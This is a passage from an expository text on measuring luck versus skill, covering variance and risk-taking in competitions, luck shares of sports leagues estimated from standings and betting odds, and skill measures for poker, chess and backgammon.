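A large field also favours competitors whose results vary a lot. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by James March, who studied how organisations learn. Many firms compete for first place, and their results follow bell curves with different means and variances. As the number of firms grows, the variance of a firm's results comes to matter more than their mean. Suppose 1,000 firms have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and one other firm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. That firm would beat any particular rival only a third of the time, but it has nearly a 2% chance of beating all of them, which is almost twenty times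 any other firm's chance of finishing first.

In March's model the winner may therefore be worse than most of the losers. In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described a model in which early success brings more success, as when people buy a song because others are buying it. The competitors differ little in merit but a great deal in the strength of this feedback. The very top performers then tend to be those with the strongest feedback and the best early luck, while the people just below them have the highest average merit.

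Liu and Tsay support this with data on 8,297 acts in the American pop charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached, on average, between 40th and 45th place with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th did best with their next single. Ordinary regression towards the average would make the biggest stars fall furthest, but it wouldn't put them behind acts that had done less well. Still, the next single's chart position is only a rough measure of merit. A novelty song can become a huge hit because it is unlike anything else the performer could make.

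### When to take risks

So far, the amount of noise has been a fixed feature of the game. Competitors can often change it, and whether they should depends on who is ahead. If A and B have different variances, the earlier formula becomes P = Φ(Z), where

Z = (expected score of A − expected score of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)

A smaller variance raises Z when A is the favourite, because the numerator is positive. When A is the underdog, the numerator is negative, so a larger variance brings Z closer to zero. Favourites should therefore play safe, while underdogs should gamble, even if doing so somewhat lowers their expected score.

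*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) illustrates this with a contest of ten shots. The player can take free throws, worth 2 points each in this game, and make 60% of them, or take three-pointers and make 40%. Both choices average 12 points, but the standard deviation is 3.1 with free throws and 4.65 with three-pointers. If his opponent has already scored 16, he has a 17% chance of beating that with three-pointers and a 5% chance with free throws. If the opponent has scored 6, his chance is 95% with free throws and 83% with three-pointers.

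A real team usually has to accept a lower expected score to increase its variance. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, considers a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-pointers, against a better team that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching entirely to three-pointers lowers the weaker team's expected score by 10% and raises its variance by 90%. Skinner finds that the switch improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left. The team will still usually lose. If it is 12 points down with 20 possessions left, the formula gives it a 1.3% chance of winning with two-pointers and 1.8% with three-pointers.

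The underdog can also shorten the game. Skinner's example is the Minnesota Timberwolves, who at the time had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers over seven games but a nearly even chance of outscoring them in any one minute. A weaker team with the lead should use up the clock before each shot. It may also benefit from doing so when slightly behind with plenty of time left, because fewer possessions give the stronger side less opportunity to pull away. This assumes the team shoots just as well after waiting, which may be optimistic.

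A team that is ahead may deliberately foul a poor free-throw shooter, a tactic known as "Hack-a-Shaq" after Shaquille O'Neal. Two one-point free throws have half the variance of one two-point shot with the same success rate. Skinner shows that fouling can therefore help the leading team even if it raises the opponent's expected score, as long as the lead is big enough and not too much time remains.

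The √n effect also determines how large a lead must be to be safe. The baseball statistician Bill James proposed a rule of thumb that a lead in college basketball is safe if it exceeds the square root of the number of seconds left. That means about 24 points with ten minutes left and 12 points with two and a half minutes left, because a quarter of the time produces half as much noise.

Professional players follow only part of this advice. Goldman and a colleague measured how much risk NBA players took by how often they attempted three-point shots. The players rightly took more risks when they were behind, but they also took more when they were far ahead.

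The incentive to gamble can make a contest worse at finding the best person. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) models a firm that can choose a chief executive from its own staff alone or also consider outsiders. If the internal competition is already fierce, admitting outsiders increases risk-taking without improving the expected quality of the winner. If outsiders are less likely than staff to be capable, the firm may do better to exclude them.

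### When repetition doesn't help

The √n effect requires luck to be independent from round to round. Luck that carries over, such as an injury that lasts all season or one mistaken assumption behind a hundred forecasts, adds up as fast as the skill gap does. In the noisy game, with Δ = 3 and σ = 5, if a tenth of the variance of each player's luck stays the same from round to round, A's chance of winning after 25 rounds is about 87.5% instead of 98%, and it never exceeds 91% however many rounds they play.

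Luck that both players share is harmless by comparison. If wind adds two strokes to every golfer's round, the differences between their scores stay the same. Skinner and Goldman cite evidence that a basketball player's successive shots are slightly correlated, and that shooting gets worse under pressure and improves just after a timeout. These effects are generally so small that treating possessions as independent is a reasonable approximation.

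Lasting luck weakens selection for skill more when extreme luck is common. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled (skill of 1) or unskilled (0). A firm's performance was its skill plus its luck, which was drawn once, when it entered the industry. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily. When luck came from a distribution with much heavier tails, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20.

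This is because a firm needed an extreme performance to survive that long, and in the heavy-tailed case extreme performances are almost no evidence of skill. A score of 2 is 2.5 times as likely to come from a skilled firm as from an unskilled one, but a score of 100 is only 1.02 times as likely, because either kind of firm would have needed enormous luck to reach it.

When firms drew new luck in every period, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising under both distributions, because each period was a separate test and skilled firms passed more of them. Adding up the scores would have worked less well, because a single freak result can dominate the total when the tails are this heavy, and the noise grows as fast as the number of rounds. Counting the rounds each competitor wins avoids this problem, since a freak result then affects only one round.

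Some contests, such as an election or a race to file a patent, take place only once. If A has a 66% chance of winning one, she can't rely on 24 more rounds to raise it to 98%. But she may be able to reduce the noise beforehand, for instance by preparing for more of the things that could go wrong. A single contest may also consist of many small, independent parts, as a basketball game does, so much of the luck averages out before the end. Luck doesn't average out in a plan where every step must succeed, because doing well at one step can't make up for failing at another.

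## Measuring luck and skill in sports leagues

The formulas so far have taken the skill gap as given, but in a real league nobody can observe it. The table shows only how often each team won. Analysts therefore calculate how far apart equally good teams would finish through luck alone, then compare that with how far apart the real teams finished.

### Subtracting the coin flips

The book chapter *Some Sports Have All the Luck* credits the idea to the baseball analyst Tom Tango and says Mauboussin brought it more attention. The method starts with each team's win share, the fraction of its games it won. Both skill and luck contribute to the variance of these shares across the league.

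The luck part comes from imagining that a coin flip decides every game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each result lies 0.5 from the average, so one game has a variance of 0.25. Averaging over n games divides that by n. The rest of the variance is skill:

Var(skill) = Var(win shares) − 0.25/n

Gilbert and Wells give the luck term as 0.25n when they describe Mauboussin's procedure. This is the variance of the number of wins, not of the share of games won. For a 162-game baseball season it is 40.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.4 wins. The variance of a win share could not be that large, because a win share is never more than 1.

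The table applies the method to the final standings of the National Football League (NFL), which has a short season, and the NBA, which has a long one.

| | NFL, 2024 | NBA, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Games per team | 17 | 82 |
| Best and worst records | 15–2 and 3–14 | 68–14 and 17–65 |
| Variance of win shares | 0.0461 | 0.0256 |
| Variance of luck (0.25/n) | 0.0147 | 0.0030 |
| Variance of skill | 0.0314 | 0.0226 |
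| **Luck share** | 32% | 12% |

The standard deviation of teams' win rates due to luck is 0.121 in the NFL and 0.055 in the NBA. An average NFL team will therefore finish at least two wins above or below its true level about a third of the time.

These estimates are rough. The variance of 32 numbers drawn from a bell curve typically differs from the true variance by about a quarter, so the NFL's luck share could easily have come out at 25% or 43%. The coin-flip assumption also overstates luck a little, because a game between unequal teams is less uncertain than a coin flip. If we replace the 0.25 with the average of p(1 − p) for teams of unequal strength, the NFL's luck share falls to 28% and the NBA's to 11%.

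Mauboussin's luck shares, averaged over several seasons, were 12% for the NBA, 31% for the Premier League (England's top soccer division), 34% for Major League Baseball (MLB) and 39% for the NFL for 2007–2011, and 53% for the National Hockey League (NHL) for 2008–2012. Some of his ice hockey teammates took offence at the NHL figure. He told Columbia Business School that it was not a judgment of the players' skill, "which is insanely high". A league of superb but evenly matched teams will have a high luck share.

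Patrick Ward repeated the calculation in *The Role of Skill vs Luck in Team Sport Winning*, using the three complete seasons before December 2022. Luck's share was 39% in the NFL, as before, and about 15% in the NBA, but it had fallen substantially in baseball and hockey. Ward checked his method on the seasons Mauboussin had used. He reproduced the baseball figure exactly and got 47.7% for hockey, where the result depends on how one counts overtime losses.

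Draws cause a similar problem in soccer. Ward counted a draw as a third of a win, which gave the Premier League an average win share of 0.462 and a luck share of 27%. But he still used a luck formula that assumes every match ends in a win or a loss. His average implies that about 23% of matches were drawn, and a draw is closer to the average than a win or a loss is. Allowing for this lowers luck's share to about 22%.

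### Pulling a record towards the average

The same arithmetic can also estimate how good a particular team is. The reliability of a set of results is one minus the luck share. Multiplying a team's distance from the average by this number, the shrinkage factor, estimates how far the team's skill is from the average.

*Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) reprints an example by the baseball analyst Phil Birnbaum. In baseball seasons up to 2009, teams' shares of games won had a standard deviation of 0.070. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.039, and skill alone 0.058 (the variances add up to the total, but the standard deviations don't). Reliability, the fraction of the variance due to skill, was therefore 0.058²/0.070², or about 69%. A team that won 100 games and lost 62 won .617 of its games, which is .117 above average. Keeping 69% of that distance gives .581,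 so a team with this record was probably a 94-win team that had been lucky.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It can happen without a team getting worse, because teams with 100 wins have, on average, had good luck, and there is no reason to expect that luck to continue.

Tango uses a shortcut. He adds 74 imaginary games to any baseball team's record, 37 won and 37 lost. The 100–62 team becomes 137–99, which is .581 again. A team that starts the season 2–6 becomes 39–43, or .476. Birnbaum was surprised that the same 74 games should work for both a full season and an eight-game start, but found that it follows from the definition of reliability:

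reliability = Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + 0.25/n) = n / (n + K), where K = 0.25/Var(skill)

K doesn't depend on n, so the number of games to add is always the same. Skill and luck contribute equally after K games. Based on the standings above, K is about 8 games in the NFL and 11 in the NBA.

The Harvard Business Review column *Skill, Luck, and the NHL's Shortened Season* (2013) made this kind of comparison when a labour dispute cut the hockey season from 82 games to 48. It equated 10 to 15 basketball games with 70 to 75 hockey games. If K is 72 in hockey, the shorter season raised the luck share from 47% to 60%.

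Tango's shortcut pulls every team towards .500, but bettors know something about each team before a season starts. The statistician Andrew Gelman compared bookmakers' forecasts with the standings after about 30 games of the 2023–24 NBA season, an analysis he reprinted in *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill* (2025). The bookmakers' forecast for the remaining games gave roughly 65% of the weight to their preseason forecast and 35% to the record so far, so they treated their preseason knowledge as equivalent to about 56 games.

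That season, the Detroit Pistons won 2 of their first 30 games, a win share of .067, after bookmakers had predicted .340. Adding 11 average games gives an estimate of .183 for the rest of the season. Gelman's weights give .244, and bookmakers by then expected .170. Detroit won 12 of its remaining 52 games, or .231. All three forecasts were much closer to this than the early record was, though one team isn't enough to show which method is best.

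Two years later the Pistons had won 24 of their first 30 games with largely the same core of players. Regression to the mean can't explain a change that large. The players had been 20 to 22 years old during the losing streak, and the blogger Paul Campos, whom Gelman quotes, wrote that each had improved enormously. The shrinkage formula assumes that skill stays the same, which is reasonable within a season but not over several.

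Gelman also compared the spread of the 30-game records with the spread expected from coin flips. The standard deviation was 0.18, against 0.09 for pure luck. He squared the ratio and concluded that skill was four times as important as luck, but four is the ratio of total variance to luck variance. Subtracting luck variance from the total leaves a skill-to-luck ratio of three to one, so luck accounts for 25% of the total variance.

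He also had doubts about the labels "luck" and "skill". If a coach devises a plan that works against one opponent, that is skill, but a model with a single strength for each team will count it as luck. An injury that keeps a star out all season is bad luck, but it affects every game, so the subtraction counts it as a lack of skill.

### A skill coefficient for 1,503 seasons

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, extended the subtraction to sports with draws and a strong home advantage. They collected 270,713 matches from 198 leagues in 84 countries, played between 2007 and 2016. The 1,503 seasons covered soccer (631), volleyball (328), basketball (310) and handball (234). For each season they calculated

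φ = (s² − σ²) / s²

where s² is the variance of the teams' final points and σ² is the variance that luck alone would produce. φ is therefore one minus the luck share. It is near 1 if skill dominates and near 0 if the season looks like a lottery.

They calculated σ² from the season's frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins, using the same frequencies for every team. In Brazil's top soccer league, for example, home teams win about half of all matches and visitors a quarter. A win is worth 3 points and a draw 1, so these frequencies determine how much an average team's total would vary by chance. They then simulated each season many times with equal teams. If the real φ fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulations, they classified the season as random.

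No basketball seasons were random by this test, compared with fewer than 1% of volleyball seasons, 7% of soccer seasons and 18% of handball seasons. Aoki and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. A basketball or volleyball match consists of a long series of points, while a soccer match has 2.6 goals on average, so one lucky goal can decide it. This is the √n effect within a single match. Scoring doesn't explain handball's higher percentage, because handball teams usually score far more goals than soccer teams. Handball clubs may be more evenly matched.

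The Premier League's φ stays around 0.77, which is a luck share of 23%, close to the 22% from Ward's data after correcting for draws. Aoki and colleagues report that the NBA's φ is always above 0.95, which is harder to believe. Teams' win totals would need a standard deviation of about 20, and in 2024–25 it was 13. That season's standings give a φ of 0.88, or a luck share of 12%, in line with Mauboussin's figure.

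φ can also be negative, when teams finish closer together than coin flips would put them. The lowest value was −1.93, for the Algerian soccer league of 2014–15, where the variance of points was only about a third of what luck alone should have produced. The researchers suggest that collusion or some offsetting mechanism can cause negative values. Chance is a possible explanation too. With 16 equal teams, a spread that narrow would occur in something like one season in a hundred, and the data include dozens of seasons in which the teams may have been nearly equal.

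Aoki and colleagues then asked how many teams they would have to remove to make a season indistinguishable from a random one. They removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated φ without its matches, and repeated this until the season met that standard. On average, they had to remove half of the teams in basketball, 40% in volleyball, 19% in soccer and 14% in handball. In Spain's top soccer league, they had to remove an average of only 3.2 of the 20 teams. They removed Real Madrid in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine.

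This supports the view that a few rich clubs account for much of the skill variance in Spanish soccer, but it doesn't show that the other 17 teams are equally good. The procedure removes teams based on their results, which reflect luck as well as skill, so the remaining teams are bound to look more alike than they are. There are also fewer matches left, which makes the remaining differences harder to detect.

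### Team strength from betting odds

Win totals don't account for the margin of victory, the strength of the opposition or who was injured. *How often does the best team win* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) uses betting odds instead, since bettors have good reason to consider all of these.

The researchers converted the odds for each game into a probability. For example, a bookmaker might offer odds at which a bet on the Chicago Cubs breaks even if they win 55.9% of the time, and a bet on their opponents, the Arizona Diamondbacks, breaks even at 46.1%. The two add up to 102%, and the extra 2% is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing 55.9% by 1.02 gives the Cubs a 54.8% chance of winning. They did this for about 55,000 games in MLB, the NBA, the NFL and the NHL from 2006 to 2016.

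When they sorted the games into ten groups by probability, they found no significant mismatch between the odds and the results, but their averages suggest a small one. In the NBA, the odds implied that home teams would win 61.5% of games, and they won 59.5%, a difference too large to be chance over 13,000 games. This could make their estimates of home advantage slightly too high, but it should have little effect on their comparison of teams, because every team plays half its games at home.

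The model is a relative of the Elo formula. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for an even chance and 1 for a chance of 73%:

log-odds of a home win = strength of home team − strength of visitors + home advantage + noise

Each team's strength can drift from week to week and season to season. The final term accounts for anything that affects a team's chances on a particular day, such as the starting pitcher in baseball.

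The standard deviation of team strength was 0.66 in the NBA, 0.56 in the NFL, 0.25 in the NHL and 0.18 in MLB. To show what these differences mean for a single game, Lopez and colleagues simulated games between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground. The better team, defined as the one more likely to win that day, had a median chance of winning of 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the NHL and 56% in MLB. The better team had at least a 75% chance in more than a quarter of NBA games, but in hardly any NHL or MLB games.

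Aoki and colleagues reached a similar figure for basketball with a different model, which estimated each team's skill from salaries, player ratings and the stability of its squad. The weaker team won about 36% of NBA games, which they call the luck component of the league's results. This rate for single games isn't comparable with Mauboussin's 12%, which is luck's share of the variance over an 82-game season. In a league of pure luck, that share would be 100%, but the weaker team would win only 50% of games.

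Lopez and colleagues also used the odds to measure how fast teams' real strength changes. From one season to the next, teams moved 31% of the way to the league average in the NFL, 38% in the NBA and MLB, and 46% in the NHL. Because strength was estimated from odds rather than wins, little of this movement can be due to changes in luck. A 100-win baseball team should therefore expect to decline, both because it was probably lucky and because good teams tend to become less good.

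### Describing a league rather than a sport

By Mauboussin's figures, luck accounts for a larger share of season results in the NFL than in baseball, even though the odds show that the better team wins a single game much more reliably in the NFL. Both are true because a baseball team plays about ten times as many games in a season. The following table shows how many games each league needs before skill and luck contribute equally. This number is the K in Tango's shortcut, calculated here from Mauboussin's luck shares.

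| League | Games per season | Luck share of a season | Games for skill to equal luck | Better team's chance in one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 16 | 39% | 10 | 64% |
| NBA | 82 | 12% | 11 | 67% |
| Premier League | 38 | 31% | 17 | – |
| MLB | 162 | 34% | 83 | 56% |
| NHL | 82 | 53% | 92 | 57% |

The last two columns divide the North American leagues into the same two pairs. The better team becomes clear quickly in basketball and American football, while baseball and hockey take eight or nine times as long. Based on the recent standings, the luck share would be only 9% in the NFL if its teams played 82 games, and 39% in the NBA if its teams played 17.

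The Noll–Scully ratio has the same weakness, because the luck share is one divided by the square of the ratio. Lopez and colleagues found that only the NBA had a wider spread of team strength than the NFL. Yet the NFL's long-run ratio of 1.55, which corresponds to a luck share of 42%, is the lowest of the four leagues and makes it look like the most balanced.

A long season can offset the randomness of individual games. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the best team finishes with the best record 31% of the time in MLB, 30% in the NFL and 32% in the NHL, even though these leagues differ greatly in how long their seasons are and how predictable each game is. The NBA's figure is higher, at 45%. The paper suggests that leagues competing for an audience may have settled on a level of randomness that keeps people interested.

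Luck evens out less in the playoffs than in the regular season because there are fewer games. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball would need 16 teams and 75-game series for its playoffs to favour the stronger teams as much as the NBA's best-of-seven series do.

The luck share also depends on who is competing. In Mauboussin's example, LeBron James would beat any child on a playground through skill alone, but a few lucky shots might decide whether he wins or loses against the Golden State Warriors. In the 2024–25 NBA standings, luck's share is 12% across all 30 teams. Without the five best and five worst records, it rises to 41%, even though the game is the same. Choosing the teams by their results exaggerates the increase.

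A high luck share may therefore reflect a noisy sport, evenly matched teams, or both. Hockey probably has both. Rank (2024), in *Why does luck play such a big role in hockey games?*, points out that an NBA team may make 35 or more baskets in a game, while a hockey team may score only once or twice. A hockey team also attempts 45 or 50 shots, which should give skill plenty of chances to matter, but sticks and skates deflect many of them at random. About a quarter of NHL games also go to overtime, and Lopez and colleagues describe overtime and the shootouts that follow as roughly coin flips.

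But the NHL's luck share changes too much for the rules of hockey to explain. The league's average Noll–Scully ratio from 1967 to 2023 was 1.98, which implies a luck share of about 26%, half of what Mauboussin found for 2008–2012. Different ways of counting ties and overtime may account for some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because teams were more unequal in some decades than in others.

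Unbalanced schedules complicate the measurement further. In all four North American leagues, teams play opponents from their own division more often than opponents from other divisions. A good team in a weak division wins extra games, and these are counted as skill in the subtraction. But the NFL also gives teams that finished high in their division some opponents that finished equally high in other divisions, which brings the standings closer together. Gilbert and Wells object to using win rates because schedules are unbalanced, and would rather estimate how each competitor would do against a randomly chosen opponent. Lopez and colleagues do much the same in their simulations.

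### Rules that make teams equal

Many leagues try to make their teams more alike. A salary cap limits how much a team can spend on players. A draft lets the worst teams choose first among the players entering the league. The usual justification is that spectators prefer games with an uncertain outcome, so a league of evenly matched teams earns more. When these rules work, they raise the luck share without changing how the game is played or how good the players are.

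Cause and effect are hard to establish here because leagues with different rules also differ in many other ways. American Soccer Analysis' *Salary Caps and Chaos* (2022) compared leagues after discarding games so that every season had the same length. Differences in how equal the teams were accounted for 89% of the variation in how predictable the leagues were. Major League Soccer, the North American league, has a salary cap and also differed consistently from the European leagues. These findings show that equality among teams makes results harder to predict, as expected from the formulas, but they are weaker evidence that the cap produced the equality. The NBA also has a cap and a draft, yet its teams have remained further apart than those of the other three leagues.

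A draft can even increase the differences for a while. The worst team has the best chance of the first pick, so a team with no hope of winning the title has a reason to lose on purpose, which is known as tanking. Lopez and colleagues found that the NBA's bad teams lie further below the average than its good teams lie above it, and suggested that tanking may be a reason. The weakest team in their data was the 2007–08 Miami Heat, who won 15 games and lost 67. If some of those losses were deliberate, the subtraction method would count them as a lack of skill.

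## Measuring luck and skill in games of cards and dice

Card and dice games are in some ways easier to study than sports leagues, because gaming websites record millions of results and anyone can calculate the exact chance of each card or roll. Yet published estimates of how much chance contributes to poker results range from under 2% to more than half. The estimates differ mainly because the studies define luck differently and measure results over anything from one hand to a year of play.

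### Past winners and future results

In a game of pure chance, a player's earlier results don't predict later ones. One test for skill is therefore to pick players who ought to be good and see how they do next. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, applied this test to the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of 57 tournaments with 32,496 entrants. They classed 720 players as highly skilled because, before the series began, those players had won an event, made a lot of money in the 2009 series or appeared in a ranking of top players.

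The 720 players earned a return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Much of the gap came from one tournament, the Main Event, whose winner collected nearly $9 million. Without it, the 720 earned 9.8% and everyone else lost 13.8%. Winnings are a noisy measure of skill because about 90% of entrants win nothing and a few win very large prizes. Prizes varied so widely among the 720 that a repeat of the series could easily have given them a return of 10% or 50%.

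Levitt and Miles also paired each skilled player with each of the others in the same tournament and compared their finishing positions. Counting only pairs in which at least one player won a prize, the skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. In baseball, teams that had reached the playoffs the year before beat teams that hadn't 55.7% of the time, so Levitt and Miles suggest that poker has a similar claim to be a game of skill. This comparison overstates the role of skill in poker relative to baseball, because anyone with the entry fee could play in most of the tournaments, whereas the baseball games were all between elite professionals. A major league team would beat amateurs far more than 55% of the time.

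In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) used a much larger sample. They bought records of 76.9 million hands of Texas hold'em played online for money from about 611,000 accounts over twelve months. (A hand is one deal of the cards, from the shuffle to the award of the pot.) They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then checked how the same players ranked in the next six.

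Ranking players by their average winnings predicted their later results poorly. Of the top tenth who kept playing, 13.6% finished in the top tenth again in the second half of the year, but 12.3% finished in the bottom tenth. Luck alone would put 10% in each. People who play few hands or bet recklessly have volatile results, so they tend to rank near the top or the bottom. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each player's average by its standard error, the amount by which chance typically moves it. On that ranking, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed at the top and 5.4% fell to the bottom. The original top tenth won 6.2 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet) per 100 hands in the second half of the year, and the original bottom tenth lost 3.9.

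Past results were still a weak guide to any one player's later results. A player's score in the first half of the year explained only 4.9% of the variance in second-half scores. The figure rose to 80% when the researchers pooled the players into 100 groups by first-half rank. Each group had an average of about two million hands in the first half and one million in the second, enough to average out the luck, as a season of at-bats does in Abelson's paradox.

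To find out how long skill takes to show, Potter van Loon and colleagues repeatedly drew random hands from the second-half records of players who ranked in the best and worst 1% in the first half. The player from the worst group was ahead 43% of the time after 100 hands, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. The earlier formula, Φ(√n × Δ/(σ√2)), fits all three figures with a single value of Δ/σ, as expected, because hands drawn at random are independent. Hands in a real session may not be, for instance if a player loses his temper after an unlucky loss, and skill would then take longer to show.

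The researchers conclude that skill predominates after about 1,500 hands, or roughly 19 to 25 hours at one table, meaning that the better player leads more than 75% of the time. If skill decides a fraction π of contests and a coin toss decides the rest, the better player wins with probability π + (1 − π)/2, which reaches 75% when π is one half. The figure of 1,500 comes from comparing the best and worst 1% of players. It rises to about 6,500 when the best and worst 10% are compared instead.

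Persistence can have causes other than skill. Players with little money may have to stop after a losing streak, before their luck can even out, and if the same people are always short of money, they will look persistently bad. Potter van Loon and colleagues checked for this by comparing equal numbers of hands for every player, and the persistence remained.

A more serious mistake is to measure skill and success over the same hands. The economist Randal Heeb did this in a report for a federal court case in New York in 2012. He estimated skill from playing style and found that it showed after only a few hundred hands. But someone who is dealt good cards bets more aggressively and wins more, so Heeb's measure of skill included some of the luck he was trying to separate from it.

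Failing to find persistence in a small sample is also weak evidence. *Is Poker A Game of Skill or Luck?* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) describes an experiment at the University of Bremen in which 150 experts and 150 average players each played 60 hands, and the researchers attributed success to luck. If those hands were as noisy as the online ones, a skill gap as large as the one between the top and bottom tenths online would have separated the two groups by less than one standard error, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

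### The spread of ratings

Another method needs only a list of who beat whom. In a game with a lot of luck, even the best players win little more than half of their games, so Elo ratings bunch together. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) describes how Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler used this fact to compare chess, poker and the German card game skat, with data from more than four million online games.

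The standard deviation of ratings was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in poker and skat. To simulate a game that is half luck, the economists created "half-chess" by replacing every second chess result with a coin toss, which reduced the standard deviation to 45. They ranked Go highest for skill, followed by chess, half-chess, poker and skat, with the simple card game Mau-Mau well below poker. A standard deviation of 30 is small but not negligible, since a player with a 30-point lead wins about 54% of single games and is ahead about three-quarters of the time after 100 games.

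An older proposal, which Gilbert and Wells take from the book *Characteristics of Games*, rests on the same idea. The book suggests lining up as many players as possible so that each beats the next at least 60% of the time. It guesses that the line would have 10 to 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. A 60% chance corresponds to a gap of 70 Elo points, and chess ratings run from about 1,000 for a novice to over 2,800 for the world champion. That range has room for about 26 players, so the book's guess for chess looks low.

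Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, explains how to calculate the ratings. Everyone starts with the same number. After each match, a player's rating changes by

k × (actual score − expected score)

where the expected score comes from the Elo formula. If k is large, ratings adjust quickly but follow every lucky streak. If it is small, they are steadier but take longer to reach a player's true level. The economists choose the k that gives the most accurate predictions for each game, then calculate the standard deviation of ratings among people who have played at least 25 matches.

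Lambrecht applied this to two-player poker matches in which both players start with equal chips and play until one has them all. In the fast version, they start with a third as many chips and have less time to think, but the compulsory bets are the same. The third column of the table shows how often a player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st. The last column shows how many matches it takes before the stronger player has a better than 75% chance of winning most of them.

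| Version | Spread of ratings | Stronger player wins | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha | 28.6 | 68.8% | 3 |
| Texas hold'em | 22.9 | 66.9% | 5 |
| Omaha, fast | 6.7 | 55.4% | 39 |
| Texas hold'em, fast | 5.4 | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas hold'em, fast, high stakes | 4.8 | 54.1% | 67 |

The speed of a match affects the spread of ratings far more than the choice of game does. A fast match often ends after a few hands, before small advantages can add up. Omaha players hold four private cards instead of two, which gives them more to work out, and Omaha ratings are slightly more spread out at both speeds. However, only 153 people had played enough matches of the slower Omaha to be counted.

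Raising the entry fee from $3.50 to $60 narrowed the spread of ratings a little, although the rules were the same. Lambrecht suggests that people who play for more money are more experienced and play closer to optimally, so they differ less from one another. This would be a small example of the paradox of skill. It also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the spread of ratings, like a league's luck share, can't distinguish a noisy game from evenly matched players.

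The spread of ratings also depends on how well they have been able to adjust. By the Elo formula, deciding half of all games by coin toss should shrink a 170-point gap to about 80 points, but the measured spread fell to 45. This is probably because noisier results require a smaller k, which keeps people who haven't played much close to their starting rating. A narrow spread may therefore partly reflect a lack of data about each player.

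### Splitting the variance inside a game

Neither of these methods looks at the cards. An alternative is to represent the game as a tree, in which every fork is either a player's decision or a chance event such as the turn of a card. Game theorists call this the extensive form. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, treat chance as an extra player and calculate how much of the variation in results comes from its moves. If Y is a player's result and C stands for all the chance events, then

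Var(Y) = Var(average of Y for a given C) + average of Var(Y for a given C)

If the same people were dealt the same deck in the same order many times, their choices would vary, and so would the results, but one could take the average result. The first term, which Cloud and Laber call the variance due to chance, measures how much this average differs from one deck order to another. The second term measures how much results vary when the cards stay the same.

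They applied this to about 150,000 hands against DeepStack, a poker program. For most of its 33 human opponents, chance accounted for 0% to 2% of the variance in profit per hand. The estimate came from a neural network that predicted the average profit from the cards alone. The second term includes anything the network failed to learn, so chance's true share may be higher.

Even a perfect estimate would not measure what most people mean by luck. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, so its variance due to chance is zero, even though the result is unpredictable when both players choose at random. Cloud and Laber show that the figure can stay at zero even if a die chooses for one side. Suppose the other side is a person who picks at random. Whichever move the die chooses, she wins, draws and loses equally often, so her average score is zero (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1). Since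 the average is the same for all three moves, its variance is zero.

If she always plays rock instead, her averages are 0 against rock, −1 against paper and 1 against scissors. Chance now accounts for all of the variance, although the die is the same as before. The measure includes the effect of chance on its own but leaves out its combined effects with the players' choices. Most of the luck in poker comes from these combined effects, because the value of a good card depends on who is still in the hand and how much they have bet. Cloud and Laber therefore take their 0–2% to mean that the deal rarely favours one side by much on average, and not as the amount of luck in poker.

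Gilbert and Wells take nearly the opposite approach in *Ludometrics*. They ignore how the game works and ask how much knowing who is playing helps to predict the result. If everyone plays rock-paper-scissors at random, this knowledge is no help, so the game is 100% luck. For one of their measures, the luck share of a single game, they estimate 59% for professional Go, 64% for top-level chess, 82% for the board game *Seasons* and 99.8% for the card game *Race for the Galaxy*.

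The figure for chess seems high for a game without dice, but the players were similarly strong, and their form varied from day to day. For the two less familiar games, the researchers used only people who had already played between 150 and 250 times, so the 99.8% may also be partly due to the similarity of the players. Their method covers every source of luck but can't separate the effect of the cards from the effect of a player's lapse. A designer who wants to change a game needs to know these effects separately. In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) compared how random the outcomes of 15 tabletop games are and, for some of them, worked out how much particular parts of the game contribute to that randomness.

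### Subtracting luck from the score

If a computer can estimate how good each position is, it can also estimate the luck in every roll or card and remove it from a player's score. In backgammon, a position's equity is a player's average result if both sides play perfectly from there, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. *A Measure of Luck* (Zare, 2000) defines the luck of a roll as the equity of the best play after the roll minus the equity before it. For example, if your equity is +0.3 before a roll and your best play after it is worth +0.5, you had +0.2 of luck. If you then choose a play worth +0.4, you made an error of 0.1.

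Over a whole game these changes add up to

final result − starting equity = net luck + net skill

where net skill is the total of your opponent's errors minus the total of yours. The starting equity is zero, because nobody knows who will win the first roll, so net skill is simply the result minus the luck.

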